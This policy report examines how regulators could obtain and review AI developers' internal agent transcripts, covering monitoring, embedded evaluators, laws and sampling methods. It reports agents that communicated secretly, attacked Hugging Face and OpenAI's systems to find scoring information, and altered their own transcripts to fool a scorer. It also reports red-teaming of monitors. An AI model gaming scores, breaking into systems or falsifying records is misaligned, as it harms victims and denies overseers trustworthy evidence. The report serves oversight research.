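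Regulators can also reduce the intrusion by collecting less. Fisheries New Zealand's *On-Board Cameras Project Privacy Impact Assessment* (2019) called video monitoring of a workplace an inherent intrusion and said the power to film fishing was not "a right to observe everything". Under the plan it assessed, cameras on trawlers would start when the crew used the winches or the net roller, and stop 30 minutes after the machinery stopped. Fisheries New Zealand also planned to protect the footage more strictly than the data reviewers drew from it. But reviewers would still note other possible offences they saw, and the agency could pass these on to other regulators.

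### Customers' conversations and the company's own agents

Privacy is a much weaker objection when an AI developer's own agent is working on the developer's own software, because the transcripts usually contain nothing that a member of the public has confided. The developer still has Fourth Amendment rights in its business records, so it should have a chance to object, as *Patel* requires. Its employees also appear in these transcripts, as slaughterhouse workers appear on camera, and they should know who may read what they type.

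But the two kinds of record are not always separate. An internal agent investigating a customer's complaint may open the customer's conversation, which then becomes part of the agent's transcript. A monitor that checks customers' conversations may quote them in its alerts. An employee may ask the company's internal assistant about his own health.

Sometimes it is also unclear who an agent is working for. A bank might use an AI developer's agent to repair the bank's software while the model runs on the developer's servers. The transcript would look much like one from the developer's own engineering team, but the code and any account details in it would belong to the bank and its customers.

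The hardest case is an agent that breaks into another organisation's systems. Officials have a very good reason to read its transcript, but the transcript may include data that the agent took from people who have never dealt with the developer. Those people did not agree to the developer's terms and may not know that it has their data.

A developer could deal with much of this overlap by labelling each run with who ordered it, and each piece of retrieved text with its source, as it records them. Officials could then open internal runs freely, with customers' text masked until a neutral reviewer approved a reason for reading it. The reviewer would also need to check a random sample of the runs labelled as customers', because a developer could otherwise hide an internal run by mislabelling it.

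## What AI developers record and which outsiders have seen it

AI developers keep records to bill customers, fix software, catch misuse and train new models, not to satisfy a regulator. The records an official could find therefore depend on which ones the company needed and how long it kept them.

| Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' prompts and the model's outputs | Developer, or a cloud company that offers the model | Depends on the contract, from no time at all to several years | What users asked and how the model answered |
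| Internal agents' transcripts | Developer | Mostly up to the developer | What an agent did on the company's own work, with its reasoning where kept |
| Monitor alerts | Developer | Mostly up to the developer | Which runs the software flagged and what staff did next |
| Evaluation and training logs | Developer, sometimes an outside tester | Mostly up to the developer | How a model behaved in tests and what its training rewarded |
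| Computing-use records | Developer and its cloud providers | Depends on each company's billing and accounting needs | Who used how many machines, and when |

### Conversations that nobody keeps

Developers publish retention periods mainly for customers' data. The periods below come from terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, and companies often revise such terms.

By default, OpenAI kept the text that business customers sent through its API for up to 30 days so that it could look for abuse. A ChatGPT conversation stayed in the user's account until the user deleted it, and OpenAI then normally erased it within 30 days. Anthropic kept consumer chats for up to five years if the user let it train models on them, and for 30 days otherwise. It could keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety software had flagged it.

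Some business customers have a "zero data retention" contract, under which the developer processes their text and returns an answer but stores neither afterwards. The developer may still keep billing totals and the results of automatic safety checks. A regulator with a standing right to open stored records therefore could not read these customers' conversations.

A court or legislature can override these periods. In May 2025, in the copyright case over ChatGPT logs, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, and it never covered customers with zero-retention contracts. A regulator that wanted an archive of customers' conversations would first need a rule requiring developers to keep one. That rule would break a promise some customers rely on.

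### Records of the company's own agents

No customer contract governs how long a developer keeps its own agents' transcripts, or whether it keeps their chains of thought. Discarding the chains of thought can make bad behaviour harder to detect. Charnock and colleagues cite an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, in which monitors caught 52 percent of bad behaviour on average when they saw only the agents' actions, and 80 percent when they could also read the chains of thought.

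An alert log covers only the runs that a monitor checks. Running the best monitor on every run is expensive, so developers often use cheap monitors widely and save the stronger ones for riskier work. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 percent of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. But its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so an official checking those monitors' alerts that week would have seen no sign of it. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to tests of this kind.

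Training logs can help explain where a behaviour came from. In one common kind of training, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error made the scores in 8 percent of these training episodes depend partly on the model's private reasoning. That could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reflects what it is doing. An official who read only the finished model's transcripts would not learn of this reason to distrust them.

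Computing-use records can show that an agent ran even if it left no transcript, though they don't show what it wrote. If an agent used machines that nobody had assigned to it, the extra hours might appear in these records. METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal computing.

### Three weeks with Anthropic's monitors

In March 2026, METR sent one researcher, David Rein, to Anthropic for three weeks. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. Rein acted as an attacker, looking for ways to defeat part of the company's internal agent monitoring and security. According to 4o4-ai's *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered his questions throughout.

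Rein found several weaknesses that nobody had identified before. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and METR did not think any of them severely undermined the company's major claims. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence for working inside a company, because an outsider reading Anthropic's published reports would probably have missed that weakness.

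The exercise tested the monitoring equipment, much like feeding bottled gas of known concentration to a chimney analyser. It did not establish what Anthropic's agents had been doing. One person examined only part of the system, and METR reported no test of whether an alert reached a reviewer in time to prevent harm.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the premises. They also found new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators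 had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future.

### The Hugging Face attack and the terms of the inquiry

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on 11 July and ended on 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and most of those attacking Hugging Face were looking for information about how the exercises were scored.

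About 95 percent of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the attack and the terms on which they studied it. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, 26 August (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The investigators had not seen that account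 before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their inquiry.

Shortly before the inquiry began, METR had set out what such an investigation would need. OpenAI provided some of it.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | No use of the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
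| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI also set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The study period excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not search OpenAI's databases themselves, but they could ask for more data.

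METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it limited how many chains of thought the investigators could quote. The investigators could describe the main terms of the inquiry and say whether they thought an important redaction had gone unexplained. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

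### How three visits widened the data

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in what they had seen.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | These transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
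| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board |

OpenAI had given them an archive of the agents' messages as well as the transcripts, so they measured the gap by picking messages at random and searching the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. During the second visit, they found 15 messages about Hugging Face in a random sample of 100, but could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

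OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it selected runs that mentioned the main message board, a simpler rule similar to one the investigators had proposed. The investigators then tried to trace another 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

This third set came closest to direct access. OpenAI still ran the search, but the investigators understood the search rule and could check the results against a second record. An official who receives transcripts from a developer could ask for both the rule and a second record.

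On 3 August the investigators proposed a wider collection but offered to continue with the existing one if they could explain its limits. OpenAI chose to keep the existing one because assembling the rest would have taken much longer. If OpenAI had not later changed course and provided the wider set, the published report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

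During the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined. The altered parts do not accurately show what the agent did or what happened as a result.

All the alterations Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. They found no agent that had successfully rewritten earlier entries, but could not rule out that one had. The true share of altered transcripts is probably somewhat higher than 7 percent, because their search missed some cases that they found by other means. More skilful alterations would also be harder to find.

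The agents' chains of thought indicate that they wanted to fool an automatic scorer, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. The investigators found no case where an agent said it wrote a false entry to mislead humans. But a false entry can mislead a human investigator whatever the agent's purpose.

Here the agents under investigation changed the record, and the developer might not know. With slaughterhouse footage or a tank's pressure log, the main worry is that the operator will do so. A hash chain cannot correct an entry that was false from the start, so developers need to record agents' actions with systems the agents cannot access, and officials need other evidence to check transcripts against.

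The chain of thought is one such check. The investigators found no sign that agents had tried to manipulate it, and some agents wrote in their reasoning that a test alteration had worked. Records held by the victim are more independent. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder. If a transcript shows an agent idle when Hugging Face's servers recorded an intrusion from it, one of the two records is wrong.

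That comparison requires accurate times, which OpenAI's transcripts lacked for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. Most estimates appeared accurate to within a few minutes, but some may have been hours off. The transcripts also had gaps, partly because an agent's working environment sometimes reset and lost the record of its recent activity.

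OpenAI copied the message archive on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the archive significantly, but an earlier copy stored separately would have left less doubt.

The transcripts still have some value as evidence. The investigators could match most of the messages they sampled to the runs that produced them, which supports their overall account of the attack. A single line in one transcript is much weaker evidence, especially if an official uses it to show that an agent did *not* do something.

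### Did OpenAI dictate the terms?

In an article republished by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, The New York Times wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation. It cited the narrow range of dates, the few days on site and the rule that researchers could study the logs only at OpenAI's offices. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article disclosed, but the investigators' own report confirms most of these limits.

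Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood and was close to the inquiry, criticized it for covering only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI employee, argued that outsiders should be able to examine AI systems because they can already examine nuclear and aircraft systems despite the owners' intellectual property.

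The investigators defended the arrangement without denying its limits, writing that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts before finishing its own inquiry, and had set an excellent precedent. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the newspaper that their view of the incident had changed in big ways over the six days. OpenAI said it had invited the researchers in, supported publication, and would use what it learned to improve future investigations.

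OpenAI gave the investigators far more than it had first planned, and the extra data changed their findings. But OpenAI also decided whether they could return, what they could study and which confidential details they could publish. Their work can support conclusions about the attack on Hugging Face, but not about the wider two-month episode.

Dependence on a company's goodwill can affect an inquiry even when the company cooperates. Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote to the report that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. The US aviation regulator faces a similar problem with flight data that airlines share voluntarily.

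### The agreements that followed

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The access can include training and evaluation data, source code, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

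Apollo's terms are the most detailed. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes its plan for a team of six to work within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report any refusal to confirm.

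*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information on security, technical or intellectual-property grounds. Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but likewise concluded that they fell short of Altman's promise.

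Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Accenture is a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to the article. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves. METR is investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems.

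## What governments can now require AI developers to show

OpenAI and Anthropic invited the outside evaluators who worked inside the companies. Governments have some powers that don't depend on an invitation, but as of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California and New York give officials a standing right to open a developer's internal transcripts. The European Commission comes closest because it can require a developer to hand over records, but it has to request them first.

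| Law or arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Degree of access | Can an official see raw internal transcripts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Records on request | Possibly, if the Commission needs them to check compliance |
| EU AI Act, logs of high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 | Records on request | Only if the system counts as high-risk |
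| California's SB 53 | In force | Periodic report | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Periodic report | No |
| US and UK government testing | Voluntary | None; officials test the model instead | Only if the developer agrees |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None for officials | Only if the developer agrees |

### The European Commission can ask for records

The AI Act sets safety duties for companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU. These duties cover any company that used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train such a model, unless the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, grants a waiver (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026).

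Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the documents the Act makes it keep, plus any other information needed to check its compliance. The request must state its purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A developer that refuses, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

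This power could amount to direct access if an official asks for, say, every transcript a particular system produced in one week. But the official has to know that the system exists, and the developer could argue that a summary is enough to check compliance.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if a developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. Officials could use this access to test how the model behaves, but they would still need Article 91 to find out what an agent did in the past.

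The Act does not require the Commission to publish its requests, so developers may have received some since enforcement began in August without the public knowing.

Many large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet the Act's safety duties. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The report must describe the chain of events and its root cause. The developer must keep the documentation for at least five years, so an official investigating an old incident may find records the company would otherwise have deleted. Meta has not signed, so it must show compliance in another way and may receive more requests for information.

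Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or safer. Kodama and Chen write that these evaluators may need to see the model's chain of thought and test a version with few safeguards, and that the code recommends giving them at least 20 working days. Officials do not get this access, and the evaluators use it to test the new model rather than to review what the company's agents have already done.

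The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, their suppliers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and national authorities can obtain the logs with a reasoned request. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that writes a developer's own software would not normally count as high-risk, so these duties would not cover its transcripts.

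### California and New York get summaries

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 does not give the office the power to demand the underlying logs.

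Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke deception.

The deadline starts when the developer discovers a problem, so it does little about a developer that is slow to notice one. OpenAI needed at least a week to find out that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Even if the law had covered that incident and required a report within an hour, the state would still have had to wait for OpenAI to discover the attack.

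SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it writes and publishes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised in its framework to keep internal transcripts for two years, for example, it could be fined for deleting them after a month. But SB 53 does not require developers to make that promise.

Outsiders have few ways to check what the state receives. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the public cannot use the state's public records law to obtain the incident reports or internal-use summaries. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

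New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires more detailed safety frameworks. Developers must also register with the state, which Kwon and Casper say will help officials identify the companies but not the systems those companies run internally. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

In their January 2026 review, Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the New York law. California does protect whistleblowers, which partly makes up for the state's limited access to records. Employees who assess or manage risk can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Officials could learn from such a report which records to look for. But an employee has to notice the problem and be willing to report it, and SB 53 still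 gives the state no general right to inspect the records.

### Models that never leave the company

Suppose an official at the AI Office wants the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. A few of the agents ran on the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official could argue that the Act covers this model and that those agents' transcripts are necessary to check whether OpenAI managed the model's risks. The other agents ran on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI could reply that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

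The Act can be read as either exempting or covering a company's internal use of unreleased AI systems. Kwon and Casper point out that Article 2(8) contains the research exemption, while Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use of a system. If a company's unreleased agents write its software every day, the company could argue that this is exempt research, while a regulator could argue that it is ordinary use covered by the Act.

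The code of practice narrows this gap by requiring signatories to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life. But Kwon and Casper found that developers must provide detailed assessments of a model's capabilities only when they release it. For a model used only internally, general policy documents are enough.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use, but some of their requirements depend on whether a developer uses a model "extensively", which neither law defines. A developer running an agent in one department might decide that this does not count as extensive use, and officials would have no internal records to check that decision against.

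Internal systems also change more often than quarterly reports are filed. A company usually releases a public model in distinct versions, but it can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools on any day. Suppose a developer sends California a summary on 1 January and gives its coding agents control of important servers on 10 January. SB 53 does not define which changes require an update between reports, so the state might not learn of this change until April.

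These gaps matter because internal models have fewer safeguards and may be able to change code or start training runs, as Kwon and Casper note. Customers and independent researchers never see these models, so they can't complain about their behaviour as they can with a public model.

### California's plan for outside verifiers

California passed two laws in 2026 on who may check AI developers. SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which test models for safety risks. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the state must certify them by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency.

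The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, required state officials to publish the application criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for work on the auditor law. The two laws mainly cover who may do the checking, so the order also called for officials and outside experts to consider requiring every large developer to embed verification organisations in its labs for periodic audits.

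In November, California published recommendations that would require independent testing and verification while a company trains, develops and deploys its models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that verifiers would get sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings.

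Neither UA.News nor the detailed list in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* mentions a recommendation to embed verifiers in the labs. A verifier could have "sufficient access" on site or remotely. It is unclear whether that access would include transcripts of the company's own agents.

Unredacted findings would still improve on the Hugging Face inquiry, in which OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication. But officials would see only the verifier's account of the evidence, and they would need a separate right to see the transcripts to check whether the verifier had missed something.

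The state would also depend on verifiers being willing to criticise the companies that give them access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers so that the companies will keep working with them. The experts recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who are not independent enough. They also suggested having officials assign auditors to companies, so that a developer could not pick a lenient one.

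Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the risk to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. In the same article, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says companies often do the minimum when an assessment is a legal requirement, which can make it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Governments could require companies to give verifiers access, but that can't make staff as helpful as Anthropic's were during METR's voluntary three-week exercise.

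Other recommendations would give the state more information without giving it access to the transcripts. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. In his September order, the governor had also asked about extending the definition of a critical incident to cover the kinds of loss of control developers had recently reported. This would address the gap that kept the Hugging Face attack outside SB 53.

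None of these recommendations is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, when they return to Sacramento. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The statement CalMatters quotes does not mention access for verifiers.

### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation conducts pre-release reviews under agreements with developers. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* says the reviews are meant to find capabilities and risks relevant to national security. It does not mention any right to access the developer's logs.

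Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, also tests models by agreement with developers. It is not a regulator and has no legal power to demand a developer's transcripts.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal safety controls and let outsiders assess them, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

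OpenAI links its agreements with four outside evaluators to this promise, according to ITPro. Apollo Research will be able to see behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged and records of how the company intervened. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

The evaluators may therefore see internal material that the accord gives no federal official a right to see. If OpenAI ended the arrangement, the government could criticise the company for breaking its promise but could not use the accord to obtain the records.

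### Proposals in Congress after the midterms

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. It would require testing of AI models and let the government stop the deployment of dangerous ones. Politico reported that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte (cited in Lau et al.). Her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state AI laws that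 are less strict.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that independent evaluators on a Commerce Department register could assess developers. Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have to tell the department within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

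The judge could act only on an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the reported terms, officials would hear promptly about an emergency but might not learn about the smaller failures that came before it. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so California could lose information it now receives. Anthropic, one of the companies the law would regulate, calls the policies sensible.

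In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the bill would let the government block the release of certain models and let companies challenge that decision in court. The senators had not published a text or agreed on who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Her position may carry more weight in January, when the Republicans lose their majority.

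Another group of senators, from both parties, has proposed disclosure requirements that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Both proposals would produce more reports written by the companies.

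An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would give the government broader power to obtain records. Developers would have to provide their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. But the bill defines deployment as making a system available outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that it provides no way to enforce its rules on systems that stay inside the company.

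None of these proposals, as reported, would let officials open a developer's stored transcripts whenever they chose.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Officials may still be able to get raw transcripts without a new AI law, because a state that sues a company can demand records relevant to the case. The publishers obtained ChatGPT logs this way in their copyright suit. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

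Congressional committees can also subpoena documents. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee that asked for every transcript from a given week could receive much better evidence than SB 53 gives California.

Lawsuits and congressional investigations work best for obtaining company records after something has gone wrong. Neither gives a safety regulator a routine way to look for problems that nobody has reported. A judge can limit a request to records that bear on the case, and the process may take months if the company contests a subpoena.

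### Whether any law requires a live feed

The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require AI developers to send a regulator a live feed. The European code of practice comes closest, requiring a developer to update the AI Office at least every four weeks on an unresolved serious incident.

This answer covers only those three laws. Illinois might have such a duty, as might countries with their own AI rules, such as China. A future federal law could also include one, since the senators' negotiations are unfinished and Trahan is still rewriting her bill.

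A California proposal would have companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This would be easier to turn into a live feed than transcripts would, because it is a number and contains nothing customers wrote. Officials could see from it that this work had suddenly increased, but they would need other records to find out what the AI agents were doing.

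## How regulators can review more data than people can read

If a law gave officials access to every transcript, they would have far more text than they could read. They would have to choose which transcripts to check, and that choice would limit what they could conclude.

### Coverage and three ways to choose

Coverage is the share of an activity that a person or program has checked. It depends on recording as well as review. If a developer logs 90 percent of its agents' runs and a monitor reads half of those logs, coverage is 45 percent. Reading every log would raise it to 90 percent at most.

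A review can cover every transcript and still check each one only shallowly. For example, a program that searches them all for the word "password" will miss almost everything relevant to safety.

Officials can choose records at random, giving each one a known chance of selection. They can also select by risk, for example by reading the runs in which an agent had administrator rights. In automated triage, software scores every record and passes the most suspicious ones to people.

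| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | How common a problem is, within a margin of error | Whether a very rare problem occurred at all |
| Risk-based selection | Whether problems occurred where officials expected them | How common problems are overall |
| Automated triage | Which records resemble problems the software can recognise | What the software missed |

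### How many transcripts to draw

A transcript counts as bad here if it shows an agent doing something officials would want to know about, such as breaking into a server. If a share p of all transcripts is bad, a transcript drawn at random is not bad with probability 1 − p, and n random draws include no bad transcripts with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad transcript is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

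A 95 percent chance requires roughly 3/p draws. The reading times below assume ten minutes per transcript.

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Random draws needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

One person would need about 28 years to read the 300,000 transcripts in the last row.

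By the same formula, an official who reads 3,000 random transcripts and finds nothing wrong can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all transcripts are bad. If the developer produces a million transcripts a day, there could still be almost 1,000 bad ones every day.

Small samples are enough for some questions. The investigators at OpenAI drew 100 random messages to test whether their set of transcripts was complete. A sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of revealing a gap that affects 3 percent of messages, but only a 0.1 percent chance of including something that occurs once in 100,000 messages.

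All these figures assume that the reader recognises any bad transcript she reads. Middleton and Abraham (2024), in *Video observation of the FMA 1 bottom longline fishery*, tested the equivalent skill in reviewers of footage from New Zealand fishing boats. When one reviewer found a seabird in a haul, the other four reviewed the same footage, generally without knowing it was a repeat. Two of the five reviewers found more than 90 percent of the birds, and one found fewer than half.

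If 1 in 1,000 transcripts is bad, a reader who misses half of the bad ones needs to draw about 6,000 transcripts, twice as many as a reader who catches them all. The reviewers' scores were probably too high, because the other reviewers did not check hauls in which the first reviewer saw no birds.

### A thousand false alarms for nine real cases

Triage can find rare problems because software can read everything, but even a good monitor raises many false alarms. Suppose a developer produces a million transcripts a day, 10 of them are bad, and its monitor flags 90 percent of the bad transcripts and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day, the monitor would flag 9 bad transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones.

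The monitor catches 9 of the 10 bad transcripts. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,990, or about 1,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,009 flags a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 are for bad transcripts.

Checking a day's flags at ten minutes each takes 168 hours, or 21 people working eight hours each. Covering weekends would take about 30 staff. Each reviewer would read 48 flags a day and find a real case about twice a week, so reviewers could easily start dismissing flags out of habit.

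Reducing the false-alarm rate saves much more work than speeding up the reviewers. At a rate of 0.01 percent, the monitor would raise about 109 flags, and three people could check them in a day. Many false alarms may also have a common cause, such as a nightly clean-up job that deletes files. Reviewers could then dismiss a hundred at once, but they might also dismiss a real case that looks like the rest.

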